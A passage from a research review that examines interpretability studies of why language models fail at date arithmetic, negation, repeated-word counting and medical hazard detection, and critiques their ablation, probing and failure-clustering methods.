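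To show this, Feucht and colleagues found the small part of the residual stream that held the result and copied it from the question about August into an ordinary addition problem. The model then tended to answer 14, whatever the problem was. Copying from 6 + 8 into a question about months tended to produce "February". They also identified 28 neurons in layer 18 that the model uses for ordinary addition and for months, weekdays and hours. Switching them off reduced accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%.

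Most of the model's mistakes seem to happen after the addition, when it turns the sum back into a month. It answered every question correctly when the sum was 12 or less, but only 55% of questions when the answer wrapped around into another year. On questions it got wrong, such as twenty months after October, copying its internal result into an addition problem still produced the correct sum (here 30) in 63% of interventions. That is close to the rate for month questions in general, so the sums on failed questions don't seem to be unusually bad.

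This also shows how well knowledge of the mechanism could predict failures. Llama got 65.3% of the month questions right, so forecasting that probability for every question gives a squared error of 0.227. Forecasting 100% for sums up to 12 and 55% for larger ones lowers it to 0.191. But anyone can work out from the question whether the answer wraps around. An even simpler rule, which separates offsets of up to 12 months from longer ones, gives 0.199. (These figures use the same questions to make and test the forecasts, so they are slightly optimistic.)

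The model doesn't use its orderly circle of months for the addition, so a linear representation of time might also go unused. Models may use their representations of years, however. In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026), replacing the year in a small part of the activations changed the verb tense that a model predicted. In *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026), pushing activations along a learned curve of years changed the release dates a model gave for songs, movies and books, although the effect depended heavily on the target year and the layer.

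A representation can also be orderly without being a straight line. According to *The Other Mind* (2025), models first encode years by their numerical size on a logarithmic scale, and in deeper layers by their distance from a reference date. A straight-line probe might underrate a model that relies on the second encoding. The missing experiment would make a model's representation of years more orderly and check whether its date arithmetic improves.

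### Errors at the end of an era

Some models make a mistake similar to Llama's with the Japanese calendar, which numbers years within an era. A new era usually begins with a new emperor. Heisei ended in its 31st year, 2019, and Reiwa began, so ten years after Heisei 27 is Reiwa 7. Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues found in *Can Language Models Handle a Non-Gregorian Calendar?* (2025) that several models often gave impossible years such as Heisei 37, which is the right sum (27 + 10) but isn't converted to the new era. Nobody has shown that these models add and convert in separate steps as Llama does, but the errors are what you would expect if they did.

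Sasaki and colleagues also tested a simpler predictor, how often the years of the later era appear in the training text. For llm-jp-3-13b, the one Japanese model they studied with public training data, this frequency had a correlation of 0.996 with accuracy. The exact figure means little because it is based on only four points, one for each change of era. But frequency is a serious alternative to both explanations, because tokenizers tend to keep common strings whole and a model has more chances to learn an orderly representation of dates that appear often in its training text.

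### Reasoning models

Reasoning models can avoid some of these problems. *Compute the Interactions, Not the Attributes* (Han and Liu, 2026) tests this with a traditional Chinese system that names days in a repeating cycle of sixty. To find a day's name, a model needs the name of one known date and the number of days between the two. The paper reports that none of eleven open models got more than 4% right when answering directly. With written reasoning, Qwen3.8-27B got 86% and Claude Opus 5.5 got 98%.

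Han and Liu also asked for the weekdays of the same dates. Without written reasoning, models with at least 4 billion parameters got between 34% and 84% right. The large difference in accuracy between weekdays and the sixty-day cycle is more than guessing can explain, although always giving the most common answer would score 21% on weekdays and only 5% on the cycle. Tokenization doesn't explain it either, because the dates were the same. Most of the wrong weekdays were off by one day, which Han and Liu take as a sign that the models recalled an association between date and weekday instead of counting.

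Older reasoning models failed on the sixty-day cycle mainly because they lacked a correctly named date to count from. The Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters stated such a date in at most 1% of their written reasoning, while the two Qwen3.8 models did so at least 99% of the time. Giving Qwen3-32B a reference table with the counting rules raised its accuracy from 2% to 29%. Missing facts were therefore part of the problem, but the model still made many mistakes applying the rules.

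Missing facts also matter in more familiar date problems. In *Measuring Iterative Temporal Reasoning with Time Puzzles*, Wang and Dong (2026) asked models to find every date that satisfied a set of clues, some of which referred to historical events. GPT-5 solved 55.3% of the puzzles without tools. When the clues stated the relevant dates, it solved 84.7%, although the calendar reasoning was otherwise the same.

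A model's low score on a strict test of dates may partly reflect badly formatted answers. *When 1+1 ≠ 2* (2026) covers questions about clock changes, time zones and week numbers, and separates badly formatted answers from wrong ones. On computer-generated questions, stating the required format raised the share of Phi-4's answers with a valid format from 75% to 98%, but its accuracy fell from 41% to 36%. On realistic questions, the same instructions raised its accuracy from 28% to 45%.

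## Why do models get negation wrong?

Tokenizers can split words and dates into awkward pieces, but they normally keep "not" as one token. Even so, open models with around 7 billion parameters often give "frog" a higher probability than "dog" as the next word after "An animal that is not an amphibian is a".

"Not" is unusual because it doesn't suggest an answer by itself. In "The Colosseum is in the country of", both "Colosseum" and "country" make "Italy" more likely, so a model can reach the answer by adding their contributions. Adding the words associated with "not" to those associated with "amphibian" wouldn't produce a non-amphibian such as "dog".

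### Suppression, construction and a shortcut

*How Language Models Process Negation* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) considers two ways a model could name an animal that is not an amphibian. In suppression, the model promotes animals in general and then lowers the scores of frogs, newts and other amphibians. In construction, it builds a representation of "not an amphibian", much as it would for a named class such as mammals, and this representation promotes "dog".

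A shortcut competes with both. "Amphibian" and "frog" often appear together in text, so an attention head that promotes words associated with "amphibian" will promote "frog" even when "not" comes before "amphibian".

Zhou and colleagues wrote 81 questions, had GPT-4 add another 81, and put each into four templates, which gave 648 items. Each item has a negated prompt and a positive one that replaces "not" with "indeed", and each prompt has its own correct answer (here "dog" and "frog"). A model gets a prompt right if it gives the correct answer a higher logit than the other prompt's answer. All six models are base models.

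The more unusual measure is sensitivity. For each prompt, take

preference for "dog" = logit of "dog" − logit of "frog"

Sensitivity is the share of items for which this preference is higher on the negated prompt than on the positive one. Suppose the preference is −5 logits after "indeed" and −1 after "not". The item counts as sensitive because the preference rose by 4 logits, but the preference is still negative, so the model gets the negated prompt wrong.

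| Model | Positive accuracy | Negated accuracy | Sensitivity | Negated accuracy, late attention off | Layers switched off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 95.2% | 50.5% | 97.4% | 67.8% | 17 to 32 |
| Qwen2.5 | 93.5% | 57.6% | 96.0% | 65.4% | 23 to 28 |
| Qwen3 | 91.8% | 55.7% | 95.2% | 64.2% | 28 to 36 |
| Gemma 2 | 96.5% | 49.7% | 97.5% | 66.1% | 27 to 42 |
| Mistral 7B | 96.3% | 45.2% | 95.1% | 65.9% | 18 to 32 |
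| OLMo 2 | 96.3% | 54.0% | 97.8% | 68.7% | 21 to 32 |

Negated accuracy is about 50%, which is chance level. A model that ignored "not" would choose "frog" as often as it does on positive prompts and score around 5%, so "not" does change the answer on roughly half of the items.

High sensitivity is weaker evidence that models understand negation. Models usually prefer "frog" strongly on positive prompts, so anything that weakened the association between "amphibian" and "frog" would count as a shift in the right direction. Zhou and colleagues repeated the calculation with random answer words and showed that the shift isn't due to chance, but that doesn't rule out a general weakening of the association.

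The choice of answers also matters a little. "Dog" competes with hundreds of other animals that aren't amphibians, while "frog" has few alternatives. Averaging the logits of several right and several wrong answers raised accuracy on negated prompts to between 53% and 64%, still far below accuracy on positive prompts.

### Switching off late attention

To test whether a shortcut causes the errors, Zhou and colleagues restricted attention from a chosen layer onward, so that each token could attend only to itself and the first token, which has no content. This ablation is fairly gentle because the last token of a prompt already gives these two positions 64% to 80% of its attention on average. Accuracy on negated prompts rose in all six models, by between 8 and 21 points.

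Positive accuracy stayed close to its normal level, so the ablation didn't simply make the models avoid the more obvious answer. The research on letter counting lacked this kind of experiment, though researchers suspect that late components override a correct answer there too.

Zhou and colleagues chose the best layer for each model using the same 648 items on which they report the improvement, and they don't mention a held-out set. Picking the best of 28 to 42 layers this way makes the gains look somewhat larger than they are. The 648 items are also only 162 questions, each written in four templates. If a model tends to get all four versions of a question right or wrong together, the effective sample size is closer to 162, and the standard error of each accuracy is nearly 4 points. Picking a layer that did well by chance is unlikely to explain the gains of 15 to 21 points in four of the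 models, but the gains of about 8 points in the two Qwen models are less certain. Choosing the layer on half of the questions and testing it on the other half would settle this.

The shortcut also explains only part of the problem. Even at the best layer, the ablation removed only a net 18% to 38% of each model's errors on negated prompts, and about a third of the answers were still wrong.

Zhou and colleagues trace the shortcut to pretraining, the initial stage in which a model learns to predict text. They tested saved versions of OLMo 2 from different points in that stage. Accuracy on negated prompts fell sharply early on, then partly recovered and levelled off, though the model was sensitive to "not" from early in training. This pattern would occur if the model learned to associate frogs with amphibians before it learned to apply "not" properly. The experiment measured only the model's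 answers, so it doesn't show when the harmful attention heads appeared.

### Does the model build "not an amphibian"?

Zhou and colleagues examined the helpful mechanism in Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. By layer 4 of 32 in Llama, a simple classifier could tell almost perfectly whether "not" had come before "amphibian" from the activations at that word. Attention around layer 14 then carries information about the negated phrase to the end of the prompt, and accuracy on negated prompts fell sharply when the researchers switched this attention off. Switching off attention around layer 17 raised accuracy, and switching it off in much later layers made little difference. The harmful "late" attention in Llama is therefore only about three layers after the helpful attention and just past the middle of the model.

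To see what the middle layers contribute, the researchers applied the logit lens to the attention output of layers 10 to 18 and listed the ten most promoted words at each layer. For "not a gas", the list included "solid", and for "not located near the ocean", it included "inland". Using another language model, GPT-OSS 120B, as a judge, they found at least one promoted word that fitted the negated phrase for over 80% of the prompts. The words that attention pushed down included some related to the original concept for only a little over 30% of prompts.

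Zhou and colleagues conclude that models use both mechanisms but rely more on construction. The two percentages aren't a fair comparison of the mechanisms. A prompt counts towards construction if one suitable word appears among 90 (ten from each of nine layers). For "not in Asia", any place on another continent is suitable, while evidence of suppression has to relate to Asia itself. The percentages also don't measure how much each mechanism changes the answer. SAE features gave some support, such as one that promotes "Windows" after a request for operating systems that are not open source, but the researchers checked about 20 prompts by hand and found interpretable features for only eight.

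Suppression looks more important in other experiments. Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, studied questions such as "What is not the capital of Spain?", mainly in Gemma 3 12B. They found three changes when the model successfully avoided "Madrid":

- Some attention heads drew less on "Spain", which weakened the retrieval of "Madrid".
- Other heads drew more on "the capital of", which kept the answer a city.
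- A set of MLP neurons promoted a favored city such as "Paris".

Yoon and colleagues doubled the changes that negation causes in 256 of these neurons. The log-probability of the original answer then fell by 8.3, while that of the alternative fell by 1.1. The main effect was therefore to make the original answer less likely.

Both results may be right, because the tasks differ. "Not an amphibian" rules out a whole class of animals, so a representation of the remaining ones is useful, whereas "not the capital of Spain" rules out a single city, so the model can keep almost everything else it would have used. The models differ too, since Zhou and colleagues studied base models and Yoon and colleagues studied models trained to follow instructions. Neither team tested both kinds of question on the same model.

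### An earlier mechanism in GPT-2?

Al Mofael, Kuhn and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Negation in GPT-2*, looked for the components that process negation in GPT-2 small. They built 12,000 pairs of sentences, such as one with "can jump" and one with "cannot jump", and measured how negation changed the probability of the same target word:

negation effect score = log-probability after the affirmative text − log-probability after the negated text

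If any positive score counts as a failure, GPT-2 failed on 100% of sentences about capital cities, 60% of those about abilities and 25% of those about driving vehicles.

These rates are hard to interpret. If the target is a correct completion such as "Paris", a model that understands negation should make it less likely after "The capital of France is not". The score would then be positive, so a good response would count as a failure. The 100% failure rate on capitals could mean that GPT-2 responded to every "not".

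The interventions are more useful. Copying activations from the affirmative sentence into the negated one had the largest effects in layers 4 to 6, particularly in attention heads 11 (layer 5) and 4 (layer 4). Al Mofael and colleagues ranked the heads on 938 pairs about abilities and tested the top ones on another 402, which avoids the selection problem in the late-attention experiment. Switching these heads off raised the score for all five forms of negation tested, while switching off random heads had little effect.

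The heads' role is less clear. Replacing their output with activations from the affirmative sentence raised the score further, meaning the target became even less likely after the negated text. If the heads carried an affirmative signal and the target was the affirmative completion, the target should have become more likely. On 360 pairs of more natural sentences, switching the heads off lowered the average score slightly, from 0.762 to 0.755, rather than raising it. Al Mofael and colleagues acknowledge the reversal and suggest that the heads may play different roles in the two kinds of text.

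In experiments on both GPT-2 and Llama, attention near the middle of the model mattered for negation (layers 4 to 6 of 12 in GPT-2 and layer 14 of 32 in Llama). In Gemma 3 12B, information about "not" reaches the end of the prompt at a similar depth, around layers 22 to 25 of 48. But the GPT-2 experiments didn't separate suppression from construction or look for a shortcut, so they don't help decide between those accounts.

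### Which negated questions should fail?

If the shortcut causes the errors, they should be most common where a concept strongly suggests one answer, as "amphibian" suggests "frog". A researcher could measure how much the harmful attention heads promote that answer on each question and use this to predict which negated questions the model will get wrong. Zhou and colleagues reported averages over all questions and didn't test this.

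On a test with equal numbers of positive and negated prompts, forecasting Llama's overall average of about 73% for every prompt gives a squared error of 0.198. A person who only checks for the word "not" can forecast 95.2% without it and 50.5% with it, which lowers the error only to 0.148. They still can't predict which negated prompts Llama will get right, and topic labels would help only if some topics had much lower negated accuracy than others.

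Yoon and colleagues came closest to testing such predictions on ordinary benchmarks. They added "not", "n't", "never" or "by no means" to questions from six benchmarks on facts, logical reasoning and images, which gave about 105,000 pairs of original and negated questions. They then checked whether a model changed its answer when a question it had answered correctly was negated. Across eight models, the answer stayed the same in 37% to 71% of cases.

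Models repeated the original answer more often when they had been more confident in it, although the strength of this pattern varied between models. Both the shortcut account and the account in which suppression is too weak predict the pattern.

Because some neurons promote a favored answer to negated questions, a model that favors "Paris" should do worse on "What is not the capital of France?" than on the same question about Spain. In 42 of 44 combinations of model and benchmark, models changed their original answer less often when it was also their most common answer to negated questions of that type. Gemma 3 12B changed its answer 34% of the time in these cases and 53% of the time in others. The true difference may be somewhat smaller, because Yoon and colleagues identified the favored answers from the same test results, which included the repeated answers.

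Even if both rates are accurate, knowing them would improve forecasts only slightly. With equal numbers of the two kinds of question, the squared error would fall from 0.246 to 0.237. Measuring the rates also requires no internal evidence, since anyone can find a model's favorite answer by reading its outputs.

Internal measurements differ between successes and failures. One attention head in Gemma 3 12B gave 36% of its attention to words such as "Spain" in the original questions. After negation, this fell to 9% when the model changed its answer but only to 17% when it repeated its original answer. The difference also appeared between wordings of the same question when one form of negation worked and another didn't, which a topic label couldn't capture.

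Strengthening the mechanism also corrected some failures. Doubling the neuron changes altered 41% of 606 repeated answers, while removing the contributions of five attention heads altered only 5%. The neurons can therefore affect the outcome, but most of the failures remained.

The mechanism doesn't yet explain why confident answers are harder to change. If the model retrieved those answers more strongly through the identified attention heads, the heads should have supported the original answer more in failures than in successes. Yoon and colleagues found no sign of this in any of four models.

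They also used their diagnosis to design a training method that requires a larger correction when the model is more confident in its original answer. After training on one benchmark, Gemma 3 12B changed its answer on 85% of questions from the other five, up from 47%. This doesn't confirm the diagnosis, because three standard training methods reached 87% to 99%. But two of those methods often made the model give the wrong kind of answer, and the third made it repeat the same few answers.

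### Do newer models still misread "not"?

Two commercial models from 2026 did poorly on the same test. GPT-5.6 Luna changed its answer in only 48% of cases and Claude Sonnet 5 in 60%, compared with 63% for the much smaller Gemma 3 27B. But people rarely ask what is not the capital of Spain, so a model trained to be helpful might treat "not" as a mistake and answer the question without it. Human reviewers checked that a sample of the questions was clear and grammatical, but Yoon and colleagues report no results for people answering them.

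A similar ambiguity probably explains one of the largest reported drops. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (Hasan, Greff and Grissom, 2026) tested 29 models on yes-or-no questions, with written reasoning turned off where possible. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 78.5% on questions that began "Is it incorrect" or "Is it invalid", but 17.5% when the wording was "Is it not correct" or "Is it not valid". Claude Opus 4.7 scored 78.1% and 20.8%.

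In conversation, "Is it not correct that he might come?" usually invites the answer "yes, it is", an ambiguity that Hasan and colleagues mention. Under that reading, every right answer flips, so Sonnet would score about 82.5% and Opus about 79%, roughly the same as for "incorrect" and "invalid". The models seem to have read the question as a person might, rather than made a logical error.

In *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance*, Elkins and Chun (2026) asked 16 models whether they agreed with statements about moral dilemmas, such as "He should rob the store", and with the same statements using "should not". Four small open models agreed with each version only about a quarter of the time. They may have ignored "not", or they may tend to disagree with any statement. Reasoning seems to help, since the largest swing between four phrasings was 0.20 for the reasoning version of Grok 4.1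 and 0.47 for the non-reasoning version. However, two of those phrasings changed more than the word "not".

Exams offer more natural questions, such as "Which of the following statements are incorrect?" *SinhalaMMLU* (2025) reports that most models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, did worse on questions containing negation. *LEXam* (Fan, Ni and colleagues, 2025) reports the same for law exams, with the clearest drop among reasoning models. Examiners may use negative phrasing for harder material, so these gaps don't isolate the effect of negation.

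The gap almost disappears for a stronger model, GPT-6 Astra, on a Turkish exam. In *Turkish MMLU Pro* (Bayram, 2026), its accuracy differed by only 1.2 points between negatively phrased questions and the rest when each question had its original five options. Bayram then added five options taken from other questions. On 981 questions used in both versions, accuracy fell by 24.4 points on the negatively phrased ones and by 5.9 points on the others. But if a question asks which animal is not an amphibian, an animal borrowed from another question is quite likely to be a second correct answer. Much of the larger drop may therefore come from the altered exam rather than the model.

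## Do failures on unrelated topics go wrong at the same stage?

Letter counting, date arithmetic and negation have little in common as topics, but a model could still go wrong at the same point between the question and the answer. One way to group the failures is by stage:

- **Lost on input:** the tokens hide information that the answer depends on.
- **Never usable:** the information gets in, but the model doesn't put it into a form it can compute with.
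- **Overridden:** the model has what it needs for the right answer, but some component pushes it towards another one.

Letter-counting failures seem to be mainly "overridden", because Datta and colleagues could recover the right count from the activations of models that then gave the wrong one. Negation failures also look overridden, because models got more negated prompts right when Zhou and colleagues restricted their later attention. Date failures occur at different stages in different languages. Errors in Arabic and Hausa vary with how the tokenizer splits the date (lost on input), while errors in English and Chinese vary with how orderly the model's representation of time is (never usable).

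These three placements are a weak test of the grouping, because it's easy to devise stages that fit three known cases. Failures in counting words and in spotting medical emergencies show how well the grouping fits other cases.

### Counting repeated words

*Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (Venkatesh, 2026) describes a counting failure that does not involve the letters inside tokens. The prompt lists the word "apple" ten times, separated by spaces, and asks how often it appears. Each "apple" is a single token, so the model only has to count ten identical tokens.

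Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen2.5 1.5B answered 8, and Llama 3.2 3B answered 14. The 3B and 7B versions of Qwen2.5 gave the correct answer, 10. When commas replaced the spaces, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen2.5 1.5B also answered 10, but Llama 3.2 1B still answered 8.

Linear probes could read the number of apples almost perfectly. In Llama 1B, R² was above 0.99 at every layer after the embedding, and in Llama 3B it was still 0.93 at the last layer. Venkatesh concludes that the models represent the correct count but fail to express it.

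The probes may have detected the length of the prompt rather than the number of apples. They read the activations at the end of the prompt, and in the lists used for the probes, the number of apples always equals the number of words. The difference matters because all five models gave a wrong count when "banana" replaced one of the ten apples. Qwen 3B answered 10, which is the length of the list.

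Venkatesh used the logit lens to trace the wrong answer to a late MLP in each failing model: layer 14 of 16 in Llama 1B, layer 26 of 28 in Llama 3B and layer 24 of 28 in Qwen 1.5B. In Llama 3B, this MLP changed the leading number from 10 to 14. The leading number before the MLP was also 10 when the list had 11 or 12 apples, so the change does not show that the MLP overrode a correct count. In Llama 1B, the leading number before the MLP was 12 for every list of 8 to 15 apples, so the MLP replaced one fixed number with another.

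The ablations are better evidence. The table shows the models' answers after Venkatesh set the MLP's output to zero or replaced it with its average on lists of different words.

| Apples in the list | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B, unchanged | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Llama 1B, zero | 7 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 16 | 16 |
| Llama 3B, zero | 8 | 8 | 14 | 10 | 14 | 14 |
| Llama 3B, average | 8 | 9 | 11 | 11 | 13 | 14 |

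The ablation corrected none of Llama 1B's wrong answers and made its one right answer wrong. Llama 3B normally answers 14 for lists of ten apples or slightly more, but with the average in place it gave three exact answers and three that were off by one. If Venkatesh used the same average for every list, the rising numbers must come from elsewhere in the model. Llama 3B therefore seems to have a rough count that this MLP overrides, but there is no such evidence for Llama 1B.

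The failure also depends on the format of the list. In Llama 3B, line breaks or vertical bars between the words worked as well as commas, and the same MLP then pushed the output toward the right answer. Llama 1B correctly counted ten copies of the digit 1, although it failed on every word and letter that Venkatesh tried.

### Missing medical emergencies

In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave models 400 patient messages and case descriptions, of which 144 contained a hazard such as a dangerous drug interaction. Qwen2.5 7B recommended urgent action for 65 of the hazards (45%). A linear probe on its activations distinguished hazards from harmless cases with an AUROC of 98.2%. The researchers subtracted the first percentage from the second and reported the difference, 53 percentage points, as the gap between the model's internal knowledge and its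 output.

That subtraction mixes a ranking score with the share of hazards the model caught. Comparing accuracy is fairer. The probe classified 96% of the 400 cases correctly and the model 70%, a gap of 26 points.

Some of the remaining gap comes from the scoring program, which searched each answer for phrases such as "call your doctor" and so missed advice like "contact the patient's healthcare provider". With a better program, the model's score rose from 65 hazards to 105 (73%), so about half of the apparent misses may have been acceptable answers.

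It is also unclear what the probe detected. A physician wrote 132 of the 144 hazards, while 188 of the 256 harmless cases were real messages. A classifier that could only tell physician-written text from real messages would get 80% of the cases right, more than the model did. The probe's AUROC was already 96% at layer 0, where the model has done little processing, so much of its success could come from the wording. *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (2026) describes a similar problem with probes for how a model reasons.

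#### Four attempts at correction

Basu and colleagues tried to make the models act on the hazards they had missed. They tested concept steering on another model, Steerling-8B, which passes information through 33,732 labelled concepts whose values a user can change. On Qwen, they set 20 SAE features to the levels those features typically had when the model caught a hazard.

The other two methods are nearly the same. Each takes the average difference in activations between caught and missed hazards and adds it to the residual stream, at layer 22 for "activation patching" and layer 23 for the "truthfulness separator vector" (TSV). A higher strength makes the added vector larger.

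| Method | Missed hazards fixed | Correct detections broken |
|---|---|---|
| Concept steering, hazard concepts off | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Concept steering, random concepts off | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
| SAE features | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Activation patching, strength 1 | 6 of 79 | 6 of 65 |
| Activation patching, strength 5 | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| TSV, strength 1 | 5 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| TSV, strength 10 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |
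| Random direction, strength 1 | 7 of 79 | 7 of 65 |
| Random direction, strength 5 | 3 of 79 | 9 of 65 |

Concept steering caused more errors than it corrected and did no better than changing random concepts. Setting SAE features had no effect, which Basu and colleagues attribute to later layers compensating for the change. A simpler explanation is that the change was too small. Their SAE had about 1,455 active features per token, so setting 20 of them left nearly all the others unchanged.

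The TSV at strength 10 gave the best result, and the comparison with random directions suggests that the choice of direction matters at high strengths. But these counts cover only the hazards. Steering that made the model recommend urgent care for almost everyone would also fix many misses, so the number of false alarms is needed to interpret the result. In some of the 19 fixes, the model may also have given the right advice before steering, but in a form the scoring program missed.

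None of this clearly places the failure at one stage. The probe doesn't show that the model had recognized a hazard, and no experiment found a component that overrode a warning.

### Which studies changed the model?

*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) compared the SAE features that mattered to a probe with those that mattered to the model's output. Switching off features that mattered to both flipped the output much more often than switching off the same number of features that mattered only to the probe.

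The case for an override therefore depends on interventions. Datta and colleagues patched activations but did not try to repair any answers. Venkatesh and the negation researchers repaired some answers by switching components off. Basu and colleagues added directions to the activations instead of removing a suspected cause.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) report the largest repairs, in *Reachability Is Not Realization*. They collected questions on which a model ranked the correct option first when comparing the options, but gave a wrong answer when it had to write one. Switching off a single MLP repaired 68% to 92% of these failures in six cases, with models from 0.5 to 31 billion parameters. It broke at most 12% of a separate set of answers that the model had got right. Switching off attention in the same layer repaired between 0% and 36% of the failures.

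Li and colleagues could also cause the failure. In a partly different set of six cases, pushing the MLP's activations one way corrected wrong answers, and pushing them the other way made between 10% and 98% of right answers wrong. This is strong evidence that the MLP affects this kind of failure. However, only 35 of 303 test records met the researchers' criteria for it, and the 92% repair rate came from a model they had damaged by removing some of its weights.

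When an intervention fails, the model may still be using the information. *Single-Position Intervention Fails* (2026) studied tasks that a model learns from examples in the prompt. A probe identified the task every time, but copying the activations at one token position never transferred the task to another prompt. The transfer worked only when the researchers copied the activations at nearly all positions.

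### One mechanism or several?

Even within Llama 3.2 3B, different failures seem to involve different MLPs. Datta and colleagues point to the last layer for failures with letters, Venkatesh to layer 26 of 28 for repeated words, and Li and colleagues to layer 20 for school science questions. The studies used different methods and not always the same version of the model, so the layer numbers aren't strictly comparable. Negation failures differ more clearly, because the harmful components are attention heads, which in Llama 3.1 8B are just past the middle layer.

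Some failures may only look like overrides. Yoon and colleagues argue that a model's adjustment for "not" is too weak. If so, the model never forms a right answer for a later component to override.

Information can also fail to reach the position where the model uses it. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* tested models on values stated early in a long prompt. With 1,024 tokens of filler text, Qwen2.5-3B got 0 of 400 questions right, but 399 when the researchers restated the value at intervals up to the question. Letter counting may fail in a similar way, with information about the word's letters lost between the word and the end of the prompt.

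Llama 3.1 8B would be a good model for a direct test because researchers have studied both letter counting and negation in its base version. Using half of the questions, researchers could find the late MLP whose ablation best repairs letter counting and the attention layers whose ablation best repairs negation. They could then test each ablation on the remaining questions of both kinds. Each ablation should repair both failures if they share a mechanism, and only the failure it was chosen to repair if they don't.

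Reporting only the errors that an ablation repairs could be misleading. Suppose the correct counts are evenly divided among 1, 2 and 3, and the model always answers 1. An ablation that makes it always answer 2 would repair half of its errors without making it count, but would also break every answer that had been right. The researchers would therefore have to report both the repaired errors and the broken answers, as Li and colleagues did.

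They would also need an unrelated failure as a control, because removing part of a model sometimes helps for reasons that aren't specific to the failure being studied. In *PragWorld* (2025), which tests how well models follow altered conversations, switching off any one of seven MLPs, some of them in early layers, raised Phi-3.5's accuracy. *TELL-TALE* (2025) found that on many tasks, answers read from a middle layer were more accurate than the model's final answers. An ablation that helped with letters, negation and dates alike might just remove a general source of error.

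The opposite result would be hard to interpret too. *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (2026) reports that the same components can support the right answer on one task and oppose it on another, so a component can take part in two failures even if ablating it doesn't repair both. Venkatesh's results for Llama 3B show that the type of ablation also matters, so researchers would have to try more than one.

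*Weight Patching* (2026) found the same broad sequence of steps in six instruction-following tasks, but little overlap among the tasks' most important attention heads and neurons. Restoring the neurons identified for one task usually helped that task most. "Overridden" failures could likewise share a pattern that different components produce.

No published study seems to have tried the same ablation on letter counting and negation, but Zhou and colleagues report a similar test. They used the logit lens to read answers to negated prompts from each layer of Llama 3.1 8B. Accuracy peaked at 53.6% at layer 30 of 32, only 3 points above the whole model's accuracy, while switching off the harmful attention added 17 points. Skipping the last two layers, where letter counts seem to go wrong, therefore hardly helps with negation. This is only weak evidence that the two failures have separate mechanisms,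 because the logit lens can be unreliable before the last layer.

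## Do questions that models fail together share an internal cause?

Ablation can show what caused a failure, but it requires the model's weights, and researchers usually apply it to one kind of question at a time. Co-failure sorting, which groups the questions that the same models get wrong, is easier because it requires only a record of right and wrong answers.

*FailureScope* (Saban, 2026) applies this idea to thousands of benchmark questions. It looks at which models passed each question and mostly ignores the content of the questions and answers, whereas ErrorAtlas sorts wrong answers by the kind of mistake.

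### How FailureScope groups questions

Saban took 2,664 questions from six benchmarks covering mathematics, science, general knowledge, programming and following instructions. Six models, including GPT-5.4 and GPT-4o, attempted every question. For another twelve models, Saban used results from an archived public leaderboard that covers only three of the six benchmarks.

Saban then filtered the questions using four of the 18 models (GPT-5.4, its small "nano" version, Claude Sonnet and Claude Haiku), keeping the 1,253 that at least one of the four failed.

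Saban represented each remaining question as a list of 18 numbers, with 1 for each model that passed and 0 for each model that failed. Across all the lists, 55.2% of the entries were missing, and Saban filled each gap with the model's average. Saban then combined each list with a vector representing the question's text, giving the list a weight of 0.9 and the text a weight of 0.1. One program compressed the result to 30 numbers per question, another searched for dense groups of questions, and GPT-5.4 labeled each group based on its five most typical questions.

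This produced 25 clusters, and Saban reports that 86.7% of them contain questions from at least two benchmarks. That percentage isn't possible with 25 clusters, since 21 would be 84% and 22 would be 88%. It matches 13 out of 15, and Saban mentions an earlier version with 15 clusters. When Saban grouped the questions by their text alone, only 40% of the clusters contained questions from more than one benchmark.

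A cluster counts as crossing benchmarks even if it contains fifty general-knowledge questions and one programming problem, so the criterion is easy to meet. The labels also fit poorly. When Saban used a second model to check ten questions from each cluster in the 15-cluster version, it rated only 54.7% as matching their cluster's label. The figure was 93.3% for arithmetic clusters and 30% for the parts of the largest cluster. The questions in a poorly labelled cluster could share a cause that is hard to describe, or they could be unrelated.

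### Finding a new model's weaknesses with fifty questions

A developer might want to know where a new model is weak without running every question. To simulate this, Saban set aside one model at a time, rebuilt the clusters from the other 17, and tried to rank the clusters from that model's weakest to its strongest using a small sample of questions.

Kendall's τ measures how well the estimated ranking matches the true one. It is the share of cluster pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order, so 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. If there are no ties, a τ of 0.81 means about 90% of the pairs are in the right order. The table gives the average τ over the 18 models for different numbers of questions.

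| How the questions are chosen | 10 | 25 | 50 | 100 | 250 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.02 | 0.31 | 0.34 | 0.54 | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| By benchmark | 0.00 | 0.24 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| By uncertainty of the outcome | 0.00 | 0.28 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 1.00 |
| By cluster | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.82 |

With 50 questions, choosing by cluster clearly beats choosing at random and probably beats choosing by benchmark, although the 95% confidence intervals for cluster and benchmark overlap slightly (0.68 to 0.94 and 0.55 to 0.73). From 100 questions on, choosing by benchmark is level or slightly ahead. τ for the cluster method falls from 0.81 to 0.74 when the number of questions doubles to 100. More questions should improve the estimate, so some of the peak at 50 may be luck.

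The larger problem is that the test measures how well each method recovers a ranking of FailureScope's own clusters. Measuring a model's score in each of several groups requires sampling from every group, whatever the groups are. If Saban had sorted the questions by first letter, sampling by first letter would probably have been the best way to find the letters on which the model scored worst. A fairer test would use each method's sample to forecast the model's results on the same set of new questions.

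### What the 0.88 measures

Saban also used other models' failures to predict whether a held-out model would fail at least half of the questions in each cluster. Copying the results of the most similar model gave an AUROC of 0.88, using the five most similar models gave 0.84, and a majority vote of all the models gave 0.74.

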